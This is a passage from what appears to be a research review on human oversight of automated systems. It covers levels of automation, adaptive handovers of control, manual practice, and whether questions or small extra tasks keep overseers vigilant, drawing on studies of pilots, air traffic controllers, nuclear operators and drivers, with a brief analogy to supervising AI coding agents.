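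Only a few experiments tested people who were not students. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. Airline pilots performed better in routine conditions with more automation, as expected, but military staff doing a task outside their speciality performed worse. These results hardly support a general rule for complex professional work.

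Experience in industry was also discouraging. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, matched five of the ten levels to ways of flying the MD-11 airliner. For example, batch processing resembled its speed, heading and altitude modes, and decision support resembled programming a flight plan. But several airlines that gave their pilots a strict ladder of levels later abandoned it, according to an official working group that Jamieson and Skraaning cite. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't form a single ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, nobody said yes when the speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful.

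Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies in a presentation called *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In the first study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track, and experts examined 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. In the second, they tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from the activity of controllers, safety devices and operators, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used.

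The other two studies compared different amounts of automation in the computerised procedures that guide operators through a job. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers without an operator's licence, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. In the other, licensed operators scored higher on awareness with more automation. They also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty, as the lumberjack effect would predict.

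Jamieson and Skraaning published the study of licensed operators in 2019 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), written by three of the meta-analysis researchers and a colleague, responded to it. Its most damaging objection is that, in the simulator, a valve in the plant would fail to close while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people who lose the automation they have been relying on. Operators with a working guide to a broken valve should do at least as well as operators without one.

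Wickens and colleagues also object to the awareness measure. Operators had to say how important various plant readings were, which an experienced operator may know without knowing the readings themselves. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect. It also gave little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

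The objection about the valve seems right, so the study cannot refute the lumberjack effect. But that doesn't make the meta-analysis a better guide to professional work. Wickens and colleagues accept that its lack of experienced operators in realistic settings is a drawback, and they leave open whether the effect applies to such operators. Balfe and colleagues provide some support that it does in *Impact of Automation*. They tested experts at three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

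Kaber later made a more modest claim for levels of automation. In a 2019 presentation, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber recommended using them early in a project to list feasible ways of dividing the work and to anticipate their effects. Designers would then use other methods to work out the details and test the result with prototypes. Levels are easier to defend as a checklist than as a way to predict how people will perform. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Thomas Sheridan, who helped invent the levels in 1978, also expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error.

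### What does partial automation cost?

The evidence for partial automation is strongest for preserving a person's ability to take over. People tend to recover better if they have been choosing actions and helping to carry them out as the situation develops. Approving a plan an hour in advance may not help, judging by the results for the students who queued their boxes. Partial automation is a much less dependable way to raise awareness. Endsley and Kiris found better comprehension when people kept the decision, but Endsley and Kaber found the opposite.

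Leaving part of the work to the person makes routine performance worse on every job, whether or not anything fails. Suppose that choosing each of a coding agent's steps adds ten minutes to a developer's hour-long job, and that a failure takes 100 minutes longer to repair if the developer has left the choices to the agent. Choosing the steps then saves time overall only if the agent fails in more than one job in ten. If the failure instead took an extra 100 hours to repair, because it destroyed a shop's order records, choosing the steps would save time if the agent failed in more than one job in 600.

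This calculation assumes that the developer chooses as well as the agent does. When the system is better than the person, leaving decisions to the person adds mistakes the system would not have made, and some may be as serious as the failures that the person's involvement was meant to prevent. An overseer with a veto can do similar harm by rejecting good decisions. Bainbridge's problem applies here too, because the people a system outperforms are the least able to judge its choices.

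Improving the system also makes the choice harder. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by Endsley, describes a conundrum in which operators know less about the situation and become less likely to be able to take over as the system becomes more capable and reliable. Failures become rarer, so partial automation has fewer chances to make up for its drawbacks, but the overseer is less prepared for each failure.

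Keeping the person in charge of choosing and acting is probably worth some lost efficiency when they do the task nearly as well as the system and may have to take over within seconds. If the system is much better and failures leave time to recover, this arrangement could do more harm than good, and it may be better to let the system do the work and keep the person informed in another way.

A designer can also vary the division of work during the job. In an experiment for Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, the level of automation affected awareness and performance more than the share of time the automation was on did, but the share of time affected workload more.

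## Does taking control back for short periods help?

Adaptive automation varies how much of the work the overseer does during the job. The system might run a task for 40 minutes, pass it to the overseer for 10, and then take it back, so that the overseer does the work often enough to stay familiar with it.

Researchers also use the term for the reverse arrangement, in which the system takes over a task to relieve an overseer who has too much to do. Handing a task back is meant to involve an overseer whose attention has drifted from it, so an experiment on one arrangement is weak evidence about the other. Reviews often count the two kinds of experiment together.

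### How control changes hands

A designer first has to choose what triggers the change in control. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) describes four kinds of trigger for cockpits. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule, based on a model of when performance will drop | The pilot flies by hand for ten minutes in every hour | It takes no account of how this pilot is doing today |
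| An event | The system starts the aircraft's defences when a hostile aircraft appears | Designers have to foresee the event, and the pilot may not need the help |
| Measured performance | The pilot gets a task back after missing several faults | It reacts only after performance has dropped, and overseers give few responses to measure |
| Measured state | The system takes over a task when the pilot's heart rate suggests overload | The signals are noisy and differ between people |

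Designers can also combine triggers. When a trigger relies on measuring the person, the result depends on what the system does with the measurement. In an experiment reported in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, adaptive automation reduced errors overall. But when a heart-rate trigger shifted only part of the task, people made roughly twice as many errors as with the other combinations of trigger and amount of task shifted.

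The designer also has to decide whether the system makes a change itself or suggests it and waits for the person to agree. Some researchers call a system adaptive only if it makes the change itself, and adaptable if the person does.

The length of the manual periods and the time between them can vary. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues expected people's skills and mental models to fade more when the system controls a task for a long time.

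Finally, the task has to go back to the system. This can happen after a fixed time, when the person asks, or when the measurement that triggered the change has returned to normal. A warning beforehand makes it less likely that the person and the system will each leave the task to the other.

### Ten minutes of watching the engines

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people monitor automation better after a short period of manual control. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did the same tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, and again had to catch the engine malfunctions that an automatic routine missed.

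The researchers compared two ways of giving engine monitoring back to people. In the model-based group, everyone took over the task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, when the researchers expected monitoring to be poor. In the performance-based group, only people who had been catching too few failures took it over. A control group left engine monitoring to the automation throughout.

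All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation was running again, both adaptive groups caught significantly more.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy collection of conference papers, contains an earlier account of what seems to be the same experiment. The experiment's 18 participants were not pilots. They caught about 35% of the failures before the manual period, and the adaptive groups caught about 62% after it. The performance-based method did about as well as the model-based one, so measuring each person's performance had no obvious advantage.

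In another paper in the collection, the adaptive groups caught about 60% of failures in the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, and the control group caught about 30%. The gap narrowed over the rest of the experiment. According to the collection's introduction, the ten-minute manual period restored detection to roughly its starting level, but detection then fell about as fast as it had the first time.

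These accounts don't fully agree. An average of 62% over the 40 minutes after the manual period is hard to reconcile with a decline from 60%, and one paper describes four sessions while another describes three. The benefit was large, but its exact size and duration are uncertain.

Experienced pilots showed the same pattern but performed better overall. In another experiment, non-pilots took over the engines twice in two hours, 20 minutes apart. They caught more failures after the manual periods than before the first one. The researchers concluded that regular manual periods could sustain the benefit, and that jobs requiring a higher standard would need them more often.

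It isn't clear why the manual period helped. It may have made people feel involved again. But someone who watches the engines without the automation also faces every malfunction, including the many that the automation would normally handle, which reminds them what a malfunction looks like and how often one happens. If that reminder is what helped, people may not need to take control at all.

The 1993 account reports hits but not false alarms, so part of the improvement may have come from people responding more readily rather than detecting better. The experiment measured detection while the automation was running, but not whether people understood the wider situation or could fly well after taking over.

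### Does the benefit last?

A later experiment in the same kind of simulation found no lasting benefit. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students repeated five-minute periods of manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable. Students caught more malfunctions and responded faster during the manual periods, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed.

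Five minutes of manual control may be too short to help. The experiment was also small, with 54 students across six conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But it tested more people than the 1993 account describes, and together the two results don't settle whether a manual period reliably improves later monitoring.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during 90 minutes of similar tasks. People looked at the automation less and less when it was perfectly reliable and never returned the task to them, and more and more when it always failed. Planned manual sessions made both trends much weaker.

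The result for perfect automation is encouraging because it suggests that manual sessions keep people from gradually abandoning a task that seems to run itself. The result for useless automation is less welcome, since people had good reason to check it more. Manual sessions seem to make people's checking steadier, but not always better matched to the system.

### When the system takes work away

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) studied the reverse arrangement in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the drone's images, decided whether the robot should go around obstacles, and answered radio messages, some of which contained questions about the situation. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the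 map moved.

Eight symbols moved during each mission. In the adaptive condition, the computer counted how many of the first four movements the person noticed. If the person noticed fewer than half, software took over identifying targets for the rest of the mission. In the static condition, the software took over at the same point for everyone, and in the manual condition it never did.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
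|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive help both improved awareness and reduced workload. Adaptive help was better than static help for noticing changes and reducing workload, but not significantly better on the situation questions. Its advantage over static help in noticing changes works out at about 35%, though the paper gives 54% in one place and 34% in another.

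The advantage of adaptive over static help is hard to explain. Adaptive help should work better because it leaves people alone when they are coping, but nearly everybody fell below the threshold, so the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. It did so at the same moment as in the static missions, which meant participants got almost identical help in the two conditions. The comparison with manual control is easier to interpret, because people with one fewer demanding task had more time to look at the map.

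That fits Endsley and Kaber's finding that students understood more when the computer did the selecting. It doesn't support the idea that people should take tasks back. The software also kept the job until the mission ended, so nobody had to take over from it.

### Who should decide when control changes?

An experiment in Morrison's collection compared handovers to automation started by the person with handovers started by the computer. Participants worked on the three flight tasks for four 20-minute sessions. In two sessions, they could hand the tracking task to the automation whenever they liked. In the other two, the computer handed it over after a warning on the screen. Each handover lasted two minutes. To make the comparison fair, the computer used the handover times another participant had chosen.

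Performance was slightly worse after automation in both cases, but less so when people made the choice themselves. It also worsened as the number of switches per session increased from three to ten. These preliminary results suggest that very frequent switches worsen performance even when each one is made for a good reason.

Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues found no such harm when control changed every ten minutes. They had 24 non-pilots work manually, then with one task automated, then manually again, and performance was no worse after the automation than before it. But ten minutes is hardly long enough for anybody to lose a skill, so the result is reassuring only about short periods of automation.

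*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, returned to the question of who decides. Its 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, completed four ten-minute sessions of a desktop simulation. They steered a target, managed fuel, watched warning lights and answered radio calls. The automation could take over any of these tasks, and scored about 80% of the maximum on most of them.

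A computer model estimated workload from the tasks active at each moment. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system chose a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the system chose one to give back to the person. The system used the model instead of heart-rate and eye sensors, which can't yet control such a system reliably.

The researchers compared voluntary and forced handoffs. With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the handoff and the aviator could not reverse it. The researchers also compared a transparent display, which showed the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a handoff, with an opaque display, which showed only the switches.

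Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension, measured with SAGAT questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose from 0.70 to 0.85 with the opaque display and from 0.57 to 0.82 with the transparent one. But one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. That should be easy to answer for someone who has just switched the automation on or off. Knowing who has which task is important but narrower than understanding the flight. Average perception scores were slightly lower with voluntary handoffs.

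The findings about transparency are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and worsened projection, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. But in their data, average projection was much better with the transparent display (0.72 and 0.54 versus 0.21 and 0.36), and self-rated workload was nearly the same in all four conditions, between 59.9 and 62.2 out of 100. One projection question was also about how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying.

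All four conditions used adaptive automation, so the experiment can't show whether it is better than a fixed division of work. The experiment does give designers a reason to ask the person before changing who does what, at least when there is time for an answer. An overloaded person may have no time to consider a suggestion, and an incapacitated person can't respond.

### What do the reviews add?

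*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation. It reports each benefit as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | about 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | about 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | about 0.50 | about 0.25 to 0.75 |

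These figures are rough. Every interval extends exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be unlikely if they had been calculated precisely. The paper also has a single author, although it describes several reviewers resolving disagreements.

The more serious problem is that the averages combine different comparisons, outcomes and systems. Some studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and others with no automation, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. The safety category mixes situation awareness with detecting critical events and recovering from failures. The studies also cover both systems that take work away from people and systems that give it back. A positive average therefore doesn't show that short manual periods prepare people for a takeover.

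Johnson reports that gains were largest with triggers based on the person's state, and smallest and least consistent with triggers based on performance. Some operators felt reprimanded by a performance trigger, or worried that the system would step in when they made a mistake.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, also found better task performance and a better understanding of the automation. They found some evidence that adaptive automation helps operators recognise and recover from automation failures, but said research on this was limited.

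### Practising without automation

Periods of manual control can also maintain skills, which is a separate purpose from awareness. A pilot can know what the aircraft is doing and still be out of practice at flying it. Ten minutes of manual control might refresh the pilot's knowledge of the current flight without improving a skill that has faded over several years.

None of the studies in Johnson's meta-analysis measured long-term skill retention, and only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation. The other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, which had left people with less practice at the critical parts of the task.

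In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues had sixteen working airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised these skills.

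Pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes on the mental tasks that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

The experiment did not follow pilots over the years, so it can't show how much skill each had lost or whether automation caused the loss. But the pattern is plausible, because flying by hand is a heavily practised physical skill, like riding a bicycle, while working out a position without a map depends on steps that a pilot may not have rehearsed since training.

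Aviation authorities recommend manual flying practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from an undesired state. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in normal service, for example when workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published similar advice that year. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management covers manual flying along with monitoring and the use of automation.

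Low workload makes practice safer, but it also limits what pilots practise. A pilot who hand-flies an approach on a clear day, with the map display on, is mainly rehearsing the skills that Casner's pilots had kept. To practise the skills those pilots had trouble with, a pilot needs to navigate without the map or diagnose a failed instrument. A simulator is a better place for this, because a mistake there harms nobody.

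Practicing to keep up a skill therefore requires a different schedule from practicing to stay aware. A simulator session every few months may maintain a pilot's skill, but the pilot can't learn from it what the aircraft they're flying today has done in the past hour. Users of AI agents face a similar choice about when to work without them.

### What manual periods cost

Every change of control can confuse people. A person who doesn't notice that a task has come back will leave it undone, and one who expects the automation to step in may wait too long to act. Johnson warns that when automation adapts in ways people don't anticipate, they can become confused about the system's mode and rely on it too much. Switching too often, or without an obvious reason, can also make people wonder whether the system is broken.

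A performance trigger hands back a task when the overseer has been missing things and is therefore poorly prepared to take over. This did little harm in the engine-monitoring experiment, where people only had to start watching the gauges. On a motorway, handing the steering to an inattentive driver could cause the kind of accident that the manual period was supposed to prevent.

Manual periods also replace the automation with a person who may be worse at the task. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 80% of engine malfunctions, and the overseer notices 35% of those it misses. Together they catch 87%. In the early experiments, non-pilots caught about 75% of malfunctions when they monitored alone, and about 62% of the automation's misses after a manual period. At those rates, if the overseer takes over for ten minutes in every 50, the overall share caught rises to about 89%.

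With a monitor that catches 95% of malfunctions, the same manual periods reduce the total caught from about 97% to 93%. The overseer still notices more of what the monitor misses, but that no longer makes up for the malfunctions the overseer misses while working alone. With these figures, manual periods lower the total once the monitor catches more than about 86%. The calculation is rough, since people's detection rates would probably change with the monitor's reliability.

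A designer could avoid most of this loss by leaving the monitor running in the background during manual periods, with an alarm for anything the overseer misses. With a monitor that catches 95%, the total would rise to about 98%. However, overseers who know about the alarm might try less hard. This approach also works better for watching than for steering, because a person and an autopilot can both watch an engine at the same time but can't both fly the aircraft.

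## Do questions and small extra tasks during monitoring help?

Answering a question every few minutes may keep an overseer involved without requiring them to take over any of the work. The automation keeps running, so the quality of the work doesn't drop if the person would have done it less well. Questions about the situation, like those in SAGAT, might also help the overseer stay aware by drawing attention to the things they cover.

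Other small tasks have nothing to do with the process. A driver might answer trivia questions while the car steers itself, for example.

Questions about the situation and unrelated extra tasks are supposed to help in different ways. An air traffic controller who is asked whether two aircraft are on course to collide has to find both on the radar screen and work out where they are going. This should update the controller's knowledge of the traffic and, over time, correct the mental model behind it. A trivia question that has nothing to do with the road is meant to restore a driver's alertness, so that the driver notices more of what happens next.

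If questions and extra tasks help by updating people's mental model, people should cope better when they have to take over, and the content of the questions should matter a great deal. If they help only by keeping people alert, any lively task should work, and it should mainly improve how reliably people detect things. Underload theories of the vigilance decrement predict that either kind of task will help, while overload theories predict that both will do harm.

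### Questions about air traffic

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tested whether asking people questions about the situation helps them stay aware of it. At Delft University of Technology, eight people from the aerospace faculty, none of them a professional air traffic controller, supervised a simulated sector of upper airspace. Software guided each aircraft through the sector and resolved conflicts, where two aircraft would come too close if neither changed course. About 12 aircraft were present at any moment, all at the same altitude, and the simulation ran at twice normal speed.

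A window beside the radar screen asked a yes-or-no question roughly every 100 seconds. Participants had 30 seconds to find the answer on the radar screen. A bar showed the time running out, and a counter showed how many answers had been right and wrong. The questions covered all three levels of awareness:

| Level | Sample questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Perception | Is this aircraft a heavy type? Does the sector have five crossing points? |
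| Comprehension | Are these two aircraft in conflict? Did this aircraft get a new heading and an instruction to fly straight to a waypoint? |
| Projection | Would a new heading for this aircraft put it in conflict with that one? Must the first aircraft overtake the second to avoid a conflict with a third? |

Each participant answered two sets of questions at different times. The lower-level set mixed perception and comprehension questions, and the higher-level set mixed comprehension and projection questions. The division between levels was loose. For instance, counting the aircraft on a route and predicting whether an aircraft would enter the sector within a certain time were both comprehension questions. Participants took longer to answer the higher-level set, so the sets differed in difficulty as well as level.

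After 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, an alarm sounded and both the automation and the questions stopped. The participant then controlled the traffic by hand for four minutes. Everyone went through an early and a late failure with each set of questions, and rated their workload every two minutes. Because the alarm alerted people to the failure, the experiment tested how ready they were to take over, but not how vigilant they were.

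Participants who had been answering higher-level questions reported a lower workload one minute after the failure. The difference was clearest when the failure came late, after 16 questions instead of four. This fits the idea that these participants already had a picture of the traffic and didn't need to build one in a hurry. But the benefit may not grow with time on watch. In *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, a 2019 master's thesis on the same experiment, Kim reports no significant interaction between question level and failure timing.

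Manual control did not improve. The level of the questions did not significantly affect how close aircraft came to one another, how long the collision alert was on, or how many heading and speed changes participants ordered. Aircraft always stayed more than the required five nautical miles apart, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in safety. Efficiency had more room to vary, but participants sent aircraft on detours of similar length after both sets of questions.

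A takeover that feels easier is still useful, because a controller with spare capacity can deal with a second problem. But an overseer who feels less strain may not control the traffic any better, and an experiment that measured only workload would not have shown this.

### What the air traffic experiment could not show

Every participant answered questions throughout the supervised periods. The original plan in Kim's thesis was for 20 participants, half of whom would have supervised without questions. Without that group, the experiment can only compare one set of questions with another, and can't show whether either set is better than no questions. The higher-level questions may have reduced the workload peak, or the lower-level ones may have raised it by drawing attention to details that didn't matter.

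The experiment also gives little evidence that the questions improved awareness. Participants answered about as many questions correctly in both sets, but some were guessing, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Half the participants found some of the higher-level questions ambiguous, such as whether a conflict would become critical in about 40 seconds. Self-rated awareness did not differ significantly either.

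The study had only eight participants, so other influences could easily have affected the results. The 29 minutes of supervision were split into three runs with pauses between them, which may have relieved the boredom the experiment was meant to create. Participants also improved with practice, and the more experienced ones could guess how many failures to expect in the second half. Kim had expected a late failure to raise workload more than an early one, but the opposite happened, which Kim attributes to learning.

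The participants' comments may be more useful than the averages. They said that questions helped when they drew attention to a pair of aircraft that would later be in conflict, but that many of the lower-level questions were trivial. If a question helps by pointing out the right pair, a display that highlighted the pair might work just as well. If it helps because the person has to work out the answer, as the generation effect would suggest, highlighting wouldn't be enough. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking about a pair in one condition and only highlighting it in another.

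Kim and colleagues doubt that their tool belongs in a working control room because it distracts the controller, doesn't explain what the automation is doing, and gives no practice in controlling aircraft. They think it may be more useful in training, where the automation could demonstrate the job while the questions guided the trainee's attention. In a later study from the same university, *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (2025), Badea, de Rooij and colleagues tried to supply the missing practice with fictional aircraft that the supervisor had to steer.

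### General knowledge and oncoming cars

In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen compared both kinds of question with no questions. Their 117 participants, mostly students and all licensed drivers, watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car, which steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards. A vehicle passed in the opposite lane every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and 68 of them crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to press a key each time a vehicle crossed.

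One group only watched. The other two also heard eight recorded yes-or-no questions at irregular times and answered aloud. The second group got very easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The third group got questions about the drive, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and had to look at something on the right-hand side of the road to answer them. No question coincided with a hazard.

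| Group | Hazards detected | Hazards missed, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 94.5% | 3.7 |
| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| Driving questions | 94.5% | 3.7 |

The general-knowledge questions prevented more than half of the misses. The benefit appeared mainly in the second half of the drive. Detection fell from the first quarter to the second in every group, but then levelled off in the general-knowledge group and fell further in the other two. Responses slowed in all three groups, from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds on average. The questions didn't significantly affect this slowing or self-rated workload.

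Some of the gain came from people being more willing to report a hazard. Participants became more reluctant to press the key over the drive, but less so in the general-knowledge group. That group also had slightly higher sensitivity, at 0.987 compared with 0.978 in the other two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mishler and Chen advise caution with such measures because willingness to report and sensitivity are hard to separate when people detect almost everything and seldom give false alarms.

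### Why did the driving questions not help?

Mishler and Chen propose that both kinds of question made people more engaged, but that the driving questions also competed with watching the road. Multiple resource theory predicts this. People can answer a spoken question about January by listening and speaking, which leaves their eyes free, but for a question about the speed limit they look to the roadside, away from the oncoming cars. On this account, looking away cancelled out the benefit of being more engaged.

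This account would also explain why neither underload nor overload theories fit the results. If dullness were the only problem, the driving questions should have helped too. Eight extra questions should have made detection worse if the task demanded too much. Mishler and Chen conclude that people lose vigilance both because they disengage and because their mental resources run down.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Answering the eight questions took perhaps five seconds each, or 40 seconds of a 45-minute drive, and none coincided with a hazard. Looking for the answers could hardly have caused people to miss two or three more hazards than the general-knowledge group. For competition to matter this much, the driving group would have had to keep looking at the roadside between questions, perhaps to be ready for the next one. Eye tracking could have shown whether they did, but the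 experiment didn't include it.

The experiment was also unlikely to detect the particular benefit of the driving questions. A car crossing the centre line is obvious to anyone who looks at it, and knowing the speed limit doesn't make it easier to see. Nobody had to take control, so better knowledge of the road couldn't have helped there either. Mishler and Chen say the next step is a driving simulator in which people can take over.

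The two experiments therefore don't show that unrelated questions are better than relevant ones. The Delft experiment measured what happens after a takeover but had no unrelated questions and no condition without questions. Mishler and Chen included both conditions but measured only detection. A fairer comparison would give one group questions about the situation, another general-knowledge questions and a third no questions, and then measure detection, awareness and performance after a takeover in all three.

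### Clicking on each arriving aircraft

An extra task can require looking without drawing people's eyes away from what they are monitoring. In an experiment published by Pop and colleagues in 2012, which Mishler and Chen discuss, people monitoring air traffic had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. Sixteen undergraduates trained for six weeks on an air traffic control simulator, then spent four weeks monitoring streams of aircraft for failures of the technology that kept the aircraft apart.

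The students got worse at detecting failures over time unless they had the clicking task and had practised for a long time. Mishler and Chen cite the experiment as evidence that a small task can prevent this decline, called the vigilance decrement. But because the task helped only after long practice, a new user who tried it for an afternoon might see no benefit.

Clicking on an aircraft gives the supervisor less information than a question about its future course would, but it makes the supervisor look at every arrival, which is part of the monitoring anyway. Looking at a roadside sign doesn't direct a driver's attention to a danger in the oncoming lane. This may be why the aircraft task helped and the sign task didn't, though the experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

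The role of practice is less clear. Clicking may take some effort at first, which uses up whatever attention it saves. After several weeks, people may be able to click almost without thinking, while the task still draws their eyes to each new aircraft. If so, designers should look for a task that becomes easy with practice but still requires people to look at the process. Bainbridge's objection to keeping a log also applies to clicking, since people can do it without noticing what they are clicking on.

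### Trivia and conversation on long drives

Most of the evidence that unrelated tasks restore alertness comes from people driving ordinary cars. The drivers already had a task, and the extra one was meant to counteract monotony and tiredness.

In Drory's 1985 simulator study of long-distance truck driving, adding a short voice task every 15 minutes improved driving. In 2009, Gershon and colleagues tested a trivia game with ten people, who each completed two simulated drives of 140 minutes. On one of the drives, the game started after an hour. It raised their physiological arousal, made them feel more alert and improved their driving. But the effect on arousal was brief, and the game helped only while it was running.

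Atchley, Chan and Gregersen tested an even simpler task in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (2014). Drivers heard a word about every four seconds and said the first word that came to mind. Everyone drove for 90 minutes on a straight, nearly empty road. One group had no extra task, one did the word task only in the last ten minutes or so, one did it at intervals throughout, and one listened to a radio programme.

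Starting the word task late made people drive much more steadily. The usual measure of steadiness is the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, which is higher when the car wanders more. In the group that started the task late, this deviation fell from 0.51 to 0.38 metres. In the last part of the drive, it was 0.55 metres for drivers with no task, 0.46 for those listening to the radio, and 0.49 for those who had been doing the word task all along.

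Brain recordings suggested that the drivers who started the task late had also become more alert. The researchers divided the strength of the slower brain rhythms by that of a faster one, so a lower ratio indicates more alertness. The ratio fell from 4.25 to 3.24 when the task began. But at the end, these drivers were not significantly more alert than those with no task, perhaps because each group had only ten people. The researchers excluded 29 of the 69 drivers for moving too much or because the equipment failed.

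The group that did the word task throughout got no such benefit late in the drive. These drivers also remembered only 34% of the billboards they had passed, compared with 64% for both the drivers with no task and those who started the task late. Nobody had told them to remember the billboards, which were irrelevant to safe driving, but the result suggests an extra task can keep people alert while they take in less of their surroundings.

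Atchley and colleagues conclude that the timing of a task matters, and that a task may stop helping once it is no longer new. They write that both groups were doing the same task at the end of the drive, but they also report that the "continuous" group did it for only two minutes of each ten-minute block after the first. The late group may have done better because it was doing more of the task at that point.

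Steadier steering isn't always a sign of alertness, either. At the start of the drive, when nobody was tired, the group already doing the word task kept a steadier lane position than the group with no task, but was no more alert according to the brain recordings. Distracted drivers may notice fewer small deviations and so make fewer corrections. In a car that steers itself, lane position doesn't reflect the driver's state at all.

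Conversation doesn't reliably help. In *Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance*, Chan and Atchley tested the popular belief that talking on the phone keeps drivers alert on a monotonous road, and found that it made their performance worse. A phone conversation can be long, and the driver has to remember what the other person said. The word task, by contrast, required almost no memory, and drivers could ignore a prompt without seeming rude.

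### Does the alertness last until it is needed?

An extra task is most useful to an overseer if it still helps when something unexpected happens. In *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014) tested drivers in a simulated automated car with a trivia game, a phone or neither. Trivia and phone calls reduced the loss of engagement and the distress that automation caused, and drivers controlled the car better while playing or talking. But they responded no faster to a sudden event afterwards.

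This seriously limits trivia as preparation for taking over. The driver may be more cheerful and engaged during the game but still be no better prepared for the next emergency. This is also consistent with the 2009 trivia study, in which the effect on arousal was brief.

Mishler and Chen's result is harder to reconcile with this. Their questions were more than five minutes apart on average and took seconds to answer, yet people detected more hazards in the long gaps between them. One explanation is that a question interrupts a driver's wandering thoughts, and attention then returns to the road. This could help for several minutes even if arousal rose only briefly. Mishler and Chen suggest something similar, but they didn't ask participants what they were thinking about, and their questionnaire showed a drop in engagement in every group.

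The experiments also measured different things. Neubauer and colleagues measured how quickly people responded to a sudden event, and neither they nor Mishler and Chen found an improvement in speed. A short task may make people less likely to miss a hazard completely without helping them respond faster.

### When is a small task likely to help?

Mishler and Chen noticed that in earlier research, the extra tasks that helped were mostly infrequent and brief, and did not overlap with the monitoring. Harmful tasks tended to be continuous, to overlap with the monitoring and to load working memory, which holds information for immediate use. For example, when Helton and Russell asked people to look for a rare letter among similar ones, detection fell further over time if people also had to keep words or locations in mind.

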